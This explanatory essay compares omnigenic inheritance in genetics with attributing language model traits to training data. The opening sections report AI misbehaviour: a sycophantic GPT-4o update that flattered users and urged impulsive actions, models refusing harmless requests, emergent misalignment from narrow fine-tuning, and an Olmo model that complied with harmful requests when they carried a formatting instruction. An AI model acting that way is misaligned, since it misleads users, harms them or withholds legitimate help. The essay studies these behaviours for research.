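# Polygenic and omnigenic inheritance as an analogy for tracing language model traits to training data

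## What is being compared when model traits are likened to genetic traits?

Developers of language models sometimes find that a model has acquired a habit they did not intend, such as flattering users or refusing harmless requests. The habit comes largely from the model's training, so developers want to know whether a small set of documents caused it, which they could find and delete. Geneticists used to ask a similar question about height and schizophrenia, and most expected a handful of genes to account for such traits. They found thousands of tiny effects spread across the whole genome. In 2017, three geneticists proposed the omnigenic model, which offers a mechanism for this spread.

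Two accounts from OpenAI illustrate why the answer for language models is hard to guess. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone but may together have tipped the model into flattery. A year later the company investigated its models' growing tendency to put goblins and gremlins into metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes model behaviour as "shaped by many small incentives", yet it traces this habit mainly to one incentive, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of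 the goblin mentions. Both cases mostly concern how OpenAI scored responses during training, so neither settles the question for training documents.

### Genes, variants and heritability

A genome is all of an organism's DNA, which in humans is about three billion chemical letters long. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells read to make a protein or another working molecule. Any two people's genomes are nearly identical. A variant is a position in the genome where people differ. A common kind, in which a single letter differs, is called a SNP (single nucleotide polymorphism).

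Some traits, such as sickle cell anaemia and Huntington's disease, depend on a single gene (Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues, 2024, *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks*). Most traits are polygenic, which means that tens to many thousands of variants influence them.

The effect size of a variant is the average change in a trait that goes with one extra copy of it. A person inherits two copies of most chromosomes and so carries zero, one or two copies of any given variant. The standard model simply adds up the effects:

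trait = average + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + remainder

Here x₁ is the number of copies of the first variant that a person carries, and β₁ is its effect size. The remainder covers environment, chance and anything else the sum leaves out. For height, *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017), which introduced the omnigenic model, estimated a median effect of 0.14 mm across all SNPs and 1.43 mm across those that passed the usual threshold of statistical significance.

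Heritability is the share of a trait's variance within a population that genetic differences account for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists introduced the concept to quantify how predictably a trait passes from parent to offspring. Under random mating, a variant with effect size β that makes up a share p of the copies in the population adds 2p(1 − p)β² to the genetic variance. For a SNP with an effect of 1.43 mm and p = 0.5, that is about 1 mm². If heights have a standard deviation of roughly 65 mm, the total variance is about 4,225 mm², so even this comparatively strong SNP accounts for only about one part in four thousand. A SNP with the median effect accounts for about one part in 430,000.

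Heritability describes variation across a population and does not divide one person's height into genetic and environmental parts. A gene that everybody has in the same form adds nothing to heritability, however essential the gene is.

Geneticists look for variants that affect a trait by running a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests variants across the whole genome, one by one, for association with the trait. The main difficulty is linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between nearby variants, which makes it hard to tell which of them affects the trait. Boyle and colleagues estimated that 62% of common single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs) are associated with a difference in height, but that only about 3.8% of SNPs cause one. Most of the other associated SNPs are just near a SNP that causes a difference.

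### How training makes a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to improve the predictions. Most companies keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI releases everything that goes into its Olmo models, which is why several of the attribution experiments of 2026 use them.

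*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages in order. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other broad material. If documents average a thousand tokens, which is only a guess, that would be almost six billion documents. Mid-training then uses 100 billion tokens that the developers chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. This stage already includes some instructions and worked reasoning. After further training on long documents, post-training turns the model into an assistant.

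Post-training has several steps. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, describes supervised fine-tuning as training on prompt-response pairs, still by predicting the next token. In direct preference optimisation, the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. These datasets are far smaller than the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 recipe up to this point and used 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150 thousand preference pairs.

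Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training. The model generates responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The score may come from user feedback, from another model or, for mathematics and code, from a fixed rule that checks the answer. The word "document" can loosely refer to a web page, a prompt with its response or a preference pair, but it fits reinforcement learning badly because the model generates the text during training, so there is no fixed list of documents.

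According to the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many kinds of character, and post-training selects and refines one of them. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) summarises this view and notes that it leaves open how coherent the resulting character will be. If this view is roughly right, a habit that first appears after fine-tuning may owe most of its content to pretraining documents, which a search of the fine-tuning data alone would miss.

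### What counts as a model trait

A model trait is a disposition that a language model shows across many prompts, such as refusing, flattering or giving harmful advice. It differs from a memorised fact, such as the name of the capital of Burkina Faso, which presumably appeared in some training documents that a researcher can search for. There is no corresponding sentence to find for flattery, which a researcher can establish only as a tendency, by scoring the model's responses to many prompts.

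Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), gives two examples of such measurements. To study a habit of doubting the date, the researchers gave Gemini models 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents from 2026 and recorded the percentage of responses that expressed scepticism about the year. To study negative emotion, they repeatedly told the model it was wrong and had a second model rate the intensity of its replies from 0 to 10. Both results vary by degree, as height does, which is one reason the comparison with polygenic traits comes to mind.

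Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Many methods estimate influence, which is how much a behaviour would change if one example had slightly more or less weight in training. Researchers can check these estimates directly with a removal test. They retrain the model without the examples identified as contributing to a trait, then compare it with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen examples.

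### Where earlier writers put the DNA

Writers who compare language models with organisms differ on what corresponds to DNA. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, proposes a "behavioral genetics" of AI in which the weights are the DNA and a model's instructions and surroundings are the environment. *LLM DNA* uses the term for a compact mathematical summary of a model's behavior, which helps identify which models descend from which. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, instead use generative models to explain biology, likening the genome to a model's compressed internal variables, evolution to the learning algorithm, and the growth of an embryo to decoding. Google DeepMind describes "hereditary traits" in Gemini and traces two of the three it studied largely to the model that wrote the training responses, so inheritance there is from one model to another.

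Slate Star Codex's *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* (2018) applies the omnigenic model itself to psychiatry and other sciences where progress is slow, and advises readers to stop looking for "the" cause of depression. None of these works compares training documents to genetic variants, and nobody seems to have developed that analogy at length in print. The table below assembles it from the literature of both fields.

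| Genetics | Language models | Hypothesis to test |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Training document | Single documents have effects that researchers can estimate separately |
| Genome | Training set | Differences between training sets account for differences in traits |
| Person | Trained model | Researchers can compare enough models with different training sets |
| Gene network | Internal representations | Many documents act on a trait through a few shared internal features |
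| Association study | Attribution study | Removing the documents with the highest estimates changes the trait |

Jeong's arrangement arguably fits the biology better, because a model runs on its weights much as a cell runs on its DNA, whereas the documents play no part after training. The case for treating documents as variants is statistical. In the sum above, let x₁ be 1 if a training set contains the first document and 0 if it does not, and let β₁ be the change that document causes in the trait. The equation then describes a collection of trained models instead of people, and the researcher, much like a geneticist, has to estimate a vast number of mostly tiny coefficients from noisy results.

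The weak point is the assumption that effects add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) starts from the observation that one example's usefulness can depend on the rest of the training data, a dependence that a plain sum cannot represent.

### What the analogy could be claiming

Someone who says that model traits are "like polygenic traits" may mean that each trait has many causes. If so, deleting a few documents probably wouldn't remove a trait. The comparison, in this sense, doesn't specify how the causes work. For example, a thousand documents could each make a model slightly more prone to flattery through a different mechanism.

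In the omnigenic model, the many causes also act through shared intermediates. Core genes affect a trait directly, while peripheral genes affect it only by changing the activity of core genes. The nearest candidate for such an intermediate in a language model is a persona feature, a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a character or manner. The evidence comes mostly from emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure computer code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a "toxic persona" feature was particularly effective in producing the behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, could induce misaligned answers or largely suppress them by adjusting single features. But the training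 data in such experiments is narrow by design, so intermediates can exist even when the sources are all of one kind. Finding a persona feature is therefore not evidence that a trait has many scattered sources.

The claim that searching for single causes misleads is a separate claim about method, and it can hold even when the causes are few. If either of two documents would be enough to give a model some habit, deleting one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Google DeepMind makes the more general point that removing a little data suits the study of behaviours that depend on a few examples, but not of behaviours that any large enough subset would produce. Under the additive model of genetics, by contrast, removing the largest effects does shift the trait. When removing data doesn't change a model's behaviour, the behaviour may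 therefore have many small causes or a few redundant ones.

Searching training data for examples that resemble a trait can miss the data that transmits it. Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports research in which one model seemed to pass on a preference for owls to other models, and in which unwanted traits could persist after the researchers had removed them from the training data.

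Still, the search sometimes works. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an Olmo 2 model that had learned from preference data to comply with harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction. Removing the 30,000 most suspect of the 378,000 preference pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%. Twenty other models had generated the data, and leaving out the contributions of the worst four cut the behaviour by 84%. Thirty thousand pairs is still a large number, but four models are few enough for a developer to act on.

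## How did genetics move from single genes to thousands of small effects?

The idea that a trait is the sum of many small genetic contributions came out of a dispute among biologists in the early 1900s. Gregor Mendel had bred pea plants and found that traits such as flower colour come in distinct types, which reappear among the offspring in simple ratios. His followers, the Mendelians, studied traits like these, for which a single gene determines which of a few forms appears. Their opponents, the biometricians, measured traits that vary continuously, such as height. According to Boyle and colleagues, the biometricians believed that Mendel's genetics could not explain continuous traits.

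The two sides also had trouble understanding each other. According to an account in Discover magazine, William Bateson, a leading Mendelian, was too weak a mathematician to follow the biometricians' arguments and dismissed them as sophistry. The biometricians around Karl Pearson had powerful statistical tools but had not adapted them to a Mendelian theory of inheritance.

### Fisher's model

The statistician R. A. Fisher largely settled the dispute with *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (1918), which showed that genes with distinct forms can produce a trait that varies smoothly. For example, if a gene has two equally common forms, one of which makes people slightly taller, then people with zero, one and two copies of the taller form make three groups in the proportions 1:2:1. A second gene with the same effect gives five groups, in the proportions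 1:4:6:4:1. Each further gene adds two more groups, and the proportions approach a bell curve. Differences in diet, illness and other circumstances blur any remaining steps between the groups.

*The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* explains that distinct genes also solved a problem in Darwin's theory. If children blended their parents' traits, variation would shrink in every generation and natural selection would soon have little to select from. Genes preserve variation because they pass intact from parent to child.

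Fisher's paper introduced the term "variance" for the average squared deviation from the mean, according to Charlesworth and Edwards (2018), in *A century of variance*. The variances of independent causes add up, so a few lines of arithmetic show how large each gene's effect must be. Suppose that a trait depends on n loci (a locus is a place in the genome), that each locus has two equally common forms, and that each copy of the taller form adds an amount a. The earlier formula for one variant's contribution, 2p(1 − p)β², then gives a²/2 per locus, so for all the loci together:

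genetic variance = n × a²/2

If height has a standard deviation of 6 cm and a heritability of 0.8, its total variance is 36 cm², of which 28.8 cm² is genetic. Each copy of a height-increasing variant would have to add about 3.8 cm if four loci produced all of the genetic variance, but only about 0.24 mm if 100,000 loci did.

A chart of people's heights can't show which of these numbers is closer to the truth. Four loci would sort people into nine genetic groups spaced 3.8 cm apart, but non-genetic differences would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 cm, enough to merge the groups into an apparently smooth bell curve. *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS* points out that Fisher could estimate genetic variance from the resemblance between relatives without knowing how many loci there were or how large their effects were. For instance, full siblings share half of their genetic variation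 on average, so in the simplest version of the model, the correlation between their heights is half the heritability.

As the number of loci grows, each effect shrinks, and the limiting case is called the infinitesimal model. Plant and animal breeders used it successfully for decades. Throughout the twentieth century, geneticists did not know whether a human trait typically depended on ten genes or ten thousand.

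### What geneticists expected to find

Most human geneticists expected a handful of loci with moderate effects, and they designed their studies accordingly. In a 1999 study that Boyle and colleagues give as an example, Neil Risch and colleagues examined families in which two siblings were autistic. If one gene contributed strongly to autism, such siblings should have inherited the same copy of that part of the genome more often than chance predicts. No region stood out clearly, and the researchers concluded that there must be many loci, "perhaps ≥15". Boyle and colleagues remark that this estimate was strikingly high at the time but "seems quaintly low now".

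If height depended on only 15 loci with equal effects, each copy of a height-increasing variant would add nearly 2 cm. A study of under a thousand people could find effects that large.

### The candidate-gene method and its failure

Family studies of this kind were laborious and could find only variants with strong effects. The Human Genome Project made it possible to test individual SNPs in groups of unrelated people, and the first widely used approach was the candidate-gene study, according to *Association Claims in the Sequencing Era*. A researcher picked a gene whose known function suggested a role in a disease, chose a common variant in it, and compared how often the variant occurred in people with and without the disease. This was affordable because the researcher had to measure only one or a few variants.

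The best-known candidate gene for depression was SLC6A4, which codes for the protein that carries the neurotransmitter serotonin back into nerve cells. It was a sensible choice because many antidepressants act on this protein. The gene also has a common variant with a "short" and a "long" version, which laboratories could measure easily. Early studies linked the short version to depression, but attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. Some researchers then proposed that the short version mattered mainly for people who had been through stress or trauma, which prompted a second wave of studies.

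By 2013, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link to depression, and few groups agreed with one another. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists 26 genes that had been examined in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. Seven of them showed a significant association. Meta-analyses of the main SLC6A4 variant disagreed, as three found a significant association and two did not.

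Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues later tested the candidates in much larger samples, using data from about 620,000 people (CU Boulder, *Do ‘depression genes’ exist?*, 2019). They chose the 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten studies of depression. For 16 of these genes, earlier research had concentrated on one variant. The team tested each of those variants against several measures of depression, from lifetime diagnosis to current severity, and checked whether it mattered more for people who had experienced childhood abuse, other trauma or poverty. They registered their main analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick favourable results afterwards.

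As a set, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than randomly chosen genes. One of the 16 variants had a very small association with current severity, and none had a convincing interaction with hardship. One gene, DRD2, stood out in one sample but not the other. The data were good enough to pick up real influences, since people who reported childhood abuse had about 1.7 times the odds of depression. In simulations, the team could still detect effects of the size that a study of a thousand people might find, even when a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses. This counts against the argument, made by defenders of the candidate genes, that large studies measure depression too crudely.

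The original samples had been far too small. In a later study of about 480,000 people, the strongest single variant raised the odds of depression by only about 4% per copy. A study needs roughly 34,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at the conventional 5% significance level. Among 103 candidate-gene studies of gene-environment interactions published between 2000 and 2009, the median sample was 345 people. A study of that size has about a 6% chance of detecting even the strongest variant's effect, barely more than the 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. It would also overestimate any such effect it did detect, because the estimate would have to be about seven times the true effect to reach significance.

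Selective reporting made matters worse. Among the same 103 studies, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate earlier ones. Failed replications also had larger samples than successful ones. Journals and authors apparently preferred to publish positive results.

Biological plausibility probably delayed the correction. A chance result was easy to believe when it fit a story about serotonin, and researchers could keep the story after almost any failed test. If a variant showed no effect by itself, they could look for one under stress or try another variant in the same gene. Each new attempt was another opportunity for a false positive.

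Keller stressed that depression is nonetheless heritable and that many variants influence it, each very slightly. Border noted that researchers have clearly linked individual genes to the risk of other diseases, including breast cancer and Alzheimer's.

### How a genome-wide association study works

In a GWAS, researchers don't choose a candidate gene in advance. They measure or infer hundreds of thousands to millions of SNPs in each participant. For each SNP, they fit a straight line that relates the trait to the number of copies of one allele a person carries. The slope is the estimated effect size. For a disease, they compare people who have it with people who don't.

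Ancestry can bias such a comparison. If a study mixed Dutch and Italian participants, for example, any variant more common in the Netherlands might appear to increase height, only because Dutch people are taller on average. Researchers therefore adjust for ancestry and sometimes check their results by comparing members of the same family.

The other danger is the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if the SNP had no relation to the trait. With a million independent tests, the usual cut-off of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million and require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which keeps the chance of any false positive in the study to about 5%. *A scientometric review of genome-wide association studies* counted 89,588 associations in the field's main catalogue in October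 2018, and 55% of them met this threshold.

Because the threshold is strict, a study needs a large sample to detect a variant with a small effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a variant, the number of people needed is roughly 40 divided by the share of the trait's variance that the variant accounts for. The table applies this rule to height under Fisher's assumption of equal loci, again with a standard deviation of 6 cm and a heritability of 0.8.

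| Number of equal loci | Effect of one copy | Share of variance per locus | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 cm | 20% | 200 |
| 15 | 2.0 cm | 5.3% | 750 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 mm | 0.08% | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.76 mm | 0.008% | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.24 mm | 0.0008% | 5 million |

Real effects differ in size, so studies find the largest ones first and detect more of the smaller ones as the number of participants grows. The first GWAS, in 2005, examined age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. Studies of other traits soon needed far more participants. Subirana-Granés and colleagues give the example of insomnia, for which studies of about 110,000 people found three loci and one of more than a million found 202.

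### Missing heritability

The first three association studies of height together included more than 50,000 people and found 54 loci, which accounted for only about 5% of the variation, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. But studies of relatives had put the heritability of height at around 80%. Geneticists called the gap "missing heritability".

The higher figure came largely from twin studies. Identical twins have the same DNA, while non-identical twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins are more alike in a trait, that suggests genes influence it. In the simplest version, researchers calculate the trait's correlation for each type of twin and double the difference, so correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 would give a heritability of 0.8. Young (2019), in *Solving the missing heritability problem*, warns that the method depends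 on several assumptions, above all that identical twins do not grow up in more similar environments than non-identical twins. If they do, the estimate is too high, which would explain part of the missing heritability.

Most of the gap, though, arose simply because studies were too small for many variants that affect height to reach the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold. In 2010, Jian Yang and colleagues found a way to measure the combined contribution of such variants without identifying any of them. They compared unrelated people, some of whom share slightly more variants than others. If pairs who share more variants are also more alike in height, the variants must jointly affect height. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2019), Yang's team found that the variants together accounted for about 45% of the variance in height.

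Boyle and colleagues illustrate the gap with a later study of height. Its 697 significant loci explained 16% of the variance in height, while all common variants together explained 86% of the expected heritability. If heritability is 0.8, 16% of the variance is 20% of the heritability, so the significant loci supplied less than a quarter of the common variants' total contribution. The 86% figure now looks high, because other estimates put that total at 40–50% of the variance, or 50–63% of the heritability. On those estimates, the significant loci supplied 32–40% of the total.

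Boyle and colleagues also tested whether the non-significant results contained real information. They identified which version of each SNP was associated with greater height in the large study, then checked whether the association had the same direction in a separate, smaller dataset. If the weak associations were only noise, the directions would have agreed about half the time, but they agreed more often, even among SNPs with p-values as high as 0.5, far from significant by any ordinary standard. From this and other evidence, they estimated that more than 100,000 SNPs independently affect height.

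Other traits show the same pattern as height. In a talk titled *Omnigenic architecture of human complex traits*, Pritchard (2018), one of the three geneticists who proposed the omnigenic model, reported that the 108 significant loci for schizophrenia accounted for about 10% of the variance that common variants explained. He reported a similar pattern for LDL cholesterol, which seemed simpler because biologists already knew of about two dozen genes in which a single mutation can severely disturb blood lipids. The significant loci explained only about 20% of its heritability, while all loci together explained about 80%.

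### What larger studies have found since

*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of height so far. It covers data on 5.4 million people and about 1.4 million SNPs, of which 12,111 had independent associations with height. These SNPs lie in 7,209 segments that cover about 21% of the genome. In people of European ancestry, SNPs within these segments accounted for essentially all of the heritability that common SNPs can explain. A random set of SNPs with similar properties accounted for only about 27% of it, so the proportion of the genome covered does not fully explain the result.

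The effects were also reproducible, unlike those reported for candidate genes. Yengo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between their estimates and those from a separate group of 49,160 Estonians. Few of the SNPs could have reached significance again in so small a group, so the researchers compared the effects as a whole.

Larger samples now improve predictions of height only slightly. Going from 2.5 million to 4 million people of European ancestry raised the number of significant SNPs from 7,020 to 9,863, but the share of variance they predicted rose by less than 2.7 percentage points. The new SNPs also tended to be close to those already found. Nearly all the regions where common variants affect height in this population have therefore been identified, though it is often still unclear which variant in a region has the effect.

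Common variants still left part of the heritability unexplained. Rare variants were the obvious candidates for the rest, because association studies had mostly relied on SNPs that at least 1% of chromosomes carry. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first published online in November 2025) used the complete genome sequences of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. It estimated how much 40 million variants jointly contribute to 34 traits and diseases, including variants that only one chromosome in 10,000 carries. It then compared these totals with heritability estimates from relatives in the UK Biobank.

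On average, the sequenced variants captured about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points and rare variants 20. For 15 traits, the authors found no significant difference between the two estimates. The fit was worse for some others:

| Trait | Heritability from sequenced variants | Heritability from relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.71 | 0.88 |
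| Body mass index | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Fluid intelligence score | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Telomere length | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Number of children | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Wainschtein and colleagues give several possible explanations for the remaining gap. Some variants are even rarer than those they counted, and others span long stretches of DNA that their sequencing method measures poorly. Interactions between genes, or between genes and the environment, may also have inflated the estimates from relatives. The 20 points for rare variants may be somewhat too high, because the researchers selected traits for which rare variants showed at least a marginally significant contribution.

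Commentators have drawn different conclusions from the new study. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* points out that three methods, applied to three different datasets, all put average heritability at about 30%. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that both camps regard the study as decisive but disagree about what it decided. The 88% figure uses estimates from relatives in the UK Biobank as its baseline, and twin studies often give higher estimates, especially for behaviour. People who trust the twin studies would therefore still consider a good deal of heritability missing, while those who suspect that shared environments inflate the twin estimates would think almost all of it has been found.

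Accounting for total heritability is much easier than finding the variants responsible. The individual associations that Wainschtein and colleagues identified explained, on average, 31% of the heritability from common variants and 11% of the heritability from rare ones.

Most of the variants lie outside the coding sequence, the part of a gene that specifies a protein. A geneticist of the 1990s would have looked inside it, because single-gene diseases usually result from changes there. In the new study, coding variants made up under 1% of all the variants counted but contributed about 17% of the heritability. The rest came from variants outside the coding sequence, many of which presumably affect how active a gene is.

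### Polygenic scores

Geneticists can use all these small effects to predict a trait without understanding any of them. A polygenic score adds up a person's variants, each weighted by its estimated effect:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ

This is the additive model of a trait with estimated effects in place of the true ones. The weight b₁ is the first variant's effect size, as estimated in an earlier association study, and m is the number of variants in the score. If one variant adds 1 mm per copy and another subtracts 0.5 mm, someone with two copies of the first and one of the second scores 1.5 mm. According to Serpico (2023), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, researchers typically choose which variants to include by trying several p-value thresholds and keeping the one that predicts best in people whose trait they already know.

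Polygenic scores often predict best when the significance threshold for including SNPs is loose. Among people of European ancestry, the 12,111 significant SNPs that Yengo and colleagues found predicted about 40% of the variance in height, while a score built from about 1.1 million SNPs, most of them far from significant, predicted about 45%. Both scores were much less accurate in people of other ancestries.

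A score that predicts 45% of the variance in height can still be far off for an individual. The standard deviation is 6 cm for height and about 4.5 cm for the prediction errors, so about one person in twenty will be more than 9 cm taller or shorter than predicted. The average height of a person's parents predicts about equally well, at 44%, and the two together predict about 55%. They complement each other because siblings inherit different variants from the same parents. Scores based on the significant SNPs explained about a third of the variance in height between siblings, and the parents' average explains none of it.

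Some of the variation that a score leaves unexplained comes from the environment and from chance. Some is genetic, but the score misses it because the variants are rare or their effects are estimated imprecisely. The formula also assumes that effects add up, so it leaves out interactions between variants. Serpico calls this assumption an idealisation and questions whether it suits medical decisions, which involve choosing a treatment as well as predicting a disease.

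A polygenic score can also include variants that don't themselves affect the trait. A SNP near a causal variant tends to be inherited with it, which is called linkage disequilibrium, so the SNP can predict the trait almost as well. Geneticists can therefore predict height fairly accurately from DNA without knowing why variants across a fifth of the genome affect it.

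## What does the omnigenic model claim, and how well has it held up?

Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model to explain why so much of the genome affects a single trait. They based it largely on height, estimating that more than 100,000 variants affect it and that 62% of common SNPs are associated with it. Because neighbouring variants usually correlate over distances of only 10,000 to 100,000 letters of DNA, Boyle and colleagues concluded that most stretches of 100,000 letters contain a variant that affects height. For schizophrenia, an earlier analysis estimated that 71–100% of million-letter stretches contribute to heritability.

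The much larger 2022 height study found a somewhat narrower spread, over about a fifth of the genome, but that fifth still consists of thousands of separate segments to explain.

### Weak signals in the expected places

If variants affect schizophrenia through nerve cells, they should cluster near genes with special roles in nerve cells. Boyle and colleagues looked for this kind of clustering in schizophrenia and in two immune diseases, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis, and found that it was present but weak. When they sorted genes by function, a category's share of the heritability depended mostly on how many genes it contained. For all three diseases, the largest category, genes whose proteins bind to other proteins, contributed the most.

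It mattered much more whether the DNA was active in the relevant cells. Each type of cell keeps part of its DNA active and the rest inactive, and SNPs in regions inactive in the relevant cells contributed little or no heritability. Among active regions, though, those active in nearly every cell type contributed about as much as those specific to the relevant type. In schizophrenia, SNPs near brain-specific genes did contribute more each, but SNPs near genes active throughout the body contributed more in total because there are more such genes.

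In people with schizophrenia, rare mutations cluster in genes that help nerve cells communicate, whereas the 108 loci from the main association study of common variants showed no significant clustering in any category of genes. Boyle and colleagues inferred that rare, damaging mutations tend to identify genes with a more direct role in the disease.

### Core genes and peripheral genes

To account for these results, Boyle and colleagues proposed that each trait has a modest number of core genes, which act on it directly. Clear examples for blood levels of LDL cholesterol are APOB, which codes for the main protein in LDL particles, and LDLR, which codes for the receptor that removes those particles from the bloodstream. Peripheral genes affect the trait only by changing what the core genes do.

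The proposal depends on how densely genes regulate one another. In many networks, such as those of social acquaintances, a few long-range links can connect any two members in a handful of steps. If gene regulation works the same way, nearly every gene active in a cell is only a few steps from a core gene, and a variant that changes the activity of any of these genes will slightly change the trait. Active genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so the peripheral genes can together account for most of the heritability even though each has a tiny effect.

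Under the omnigenic model, a gene or variant can still have no effect on a given trait. The model concerns genes that are active in cells relevant to the trait, so a gene that only liver cells use should not affect a trait that depends entirely on the brain. A variant near an active gene affects the trait only if it changes that gene's activity or product, and by the 2017 estimate about 96% of SNPs have no effect on height. Some genes that could affect a trait may add nothing to its heritability because they have no variants that alter their activity.

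Fisher's infinitesimal model also assumes a vast number of small genetic effects, but it is a statistical description that doesn't specify how they influence the trait. The omnigenic model proposes a mechanism, which researchers can test separately from the claim about how many variants are involved.

### The formal model of 2019

Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) turned the proposal into equations in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*. They define a core gene as one whose product affects the trait directly, rather than by regulating another gene. All other genes that are active in the relevant cells are peripheral. So if researchers knew the activity and coding sequence of all of a person's core genes, they would learn nothing more about the trait from the peripheral genes.

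The trait is then a weighted sum of core-gene activity:

trait = average + γ₁a₁ + γ₂a₂ + … + γ_M a_M + remainder

Here M is the number of core genes, a₁ is how far the first one's activity is from the population average, and γ₁ is the change in the trait for each unit of that activity. Peripheral genes don't appear in the sum because their direct effect is zero. They affect the trait indirectly, by helping to determine a₁, a₂ and the rest.

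A variant can change a core gene's activity locally, by altering the DNA near that gene, or from a distance, by altering another gene that regulates it. Geneticists call these cis and trans effects. With Lⱼ for the variance in gene j's activity that comes from local variants, Dⱼ for the variance from distant ones, and Cⱼₖ for the genetic covariance between the activities of genes j and k, the genetic variance of the trait has three parts:

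genetic variance = Σ γⱼ²Lⱼ + Σ γⱼ²Dⱼ + Σ 2γⱼγₖCⱼₖ

The last sum runs over every pair of core genes. A covariance is positive when the same variants tend to raise or lower the expression of both genes together. Unless the two genes are neighbours, a shared variant must act from a distance on at least one of them, so Liu and colleagues count the covariances as distant effects too.

Liu and colleagues estimated the balance between local and distant effects from studies of gene activity in humans, mice, fruit flies and yeast. In nearly all of these studies, distant variants accounted for 60–90% of the heritability of a typical gene's activity, and they use 70% as a round figure. But individual distant effects are very hard to detect. Only a handful reached significance in blood samples from 913 people, which suggests that a typical gene has a great many weak distant regulators.

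Suppose a trait has 100 core genes, each with γ = 1, and the genetic variance in each gene's activity is 1, of which 0.3 is local and 0.7 is distant. If the genes vary independently, the covariances are zero, so the total genetic variance is 100 and the local share is 30%.

Now suppose that every pair of core genes has a genetic correlation of 0.05. There are 4,950 pairs, and each adds 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, or 495 altogether. The total rises to 595, while the local part is still 30, so the local share falls to about 5%. In general, for equal core genes with an average correlation of r:

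local share = 0.3 / (1 + (M − 1)r)

| Number of core genes | Local share at r = 0 | Local share at r = 0.01 | Local share at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 28% | 21% |
| 100 | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 3% | 0.6% |

The share falls so quickly because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of genes. Barely noticeable correlations between pairs of genes can therefore move almost all the heritability away from the core genes.

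The argument is weakest on whether real core genes have such correlations. Liu and colleagues examined published estimates of genetic correlations between genes in blood. Among the 10% of pairs whose activity was most strongly correlated, the average genetic correlation was 0.12, more than the example needs. But across all pairs, positive and negative correlations were about equally common, so they would largely cancel if core genes were like other genes. The covariances can dominate only if genes that push a trait in the same direction tend to rise and fall in activity together. Liu and colleagues consider this plausible but say it needs further study. Without this coordination, the model still places 70% of heritability away from the core genes, but not nearly all of it.

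### Master regulators

The same equations give the effect of a single variant. If a variant changes the activity of core gene j by αⱼ, its total effect on the trait is the sum over all the core genes it reaches:

effect of one copy = α₁γ₁ + α₂γ₂ + … + α_Mγ_M

For example, a variant might affect 100 core genes and shift height by 0.01 mm through each of them. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1 mm. If all the shifts are in the same direction, the total is 1 mm. A variant's contribution to variance depends on the square of its effect, so the variant whose shifts all align contributes about 100 times as much heritability as the one whose shifts are random.

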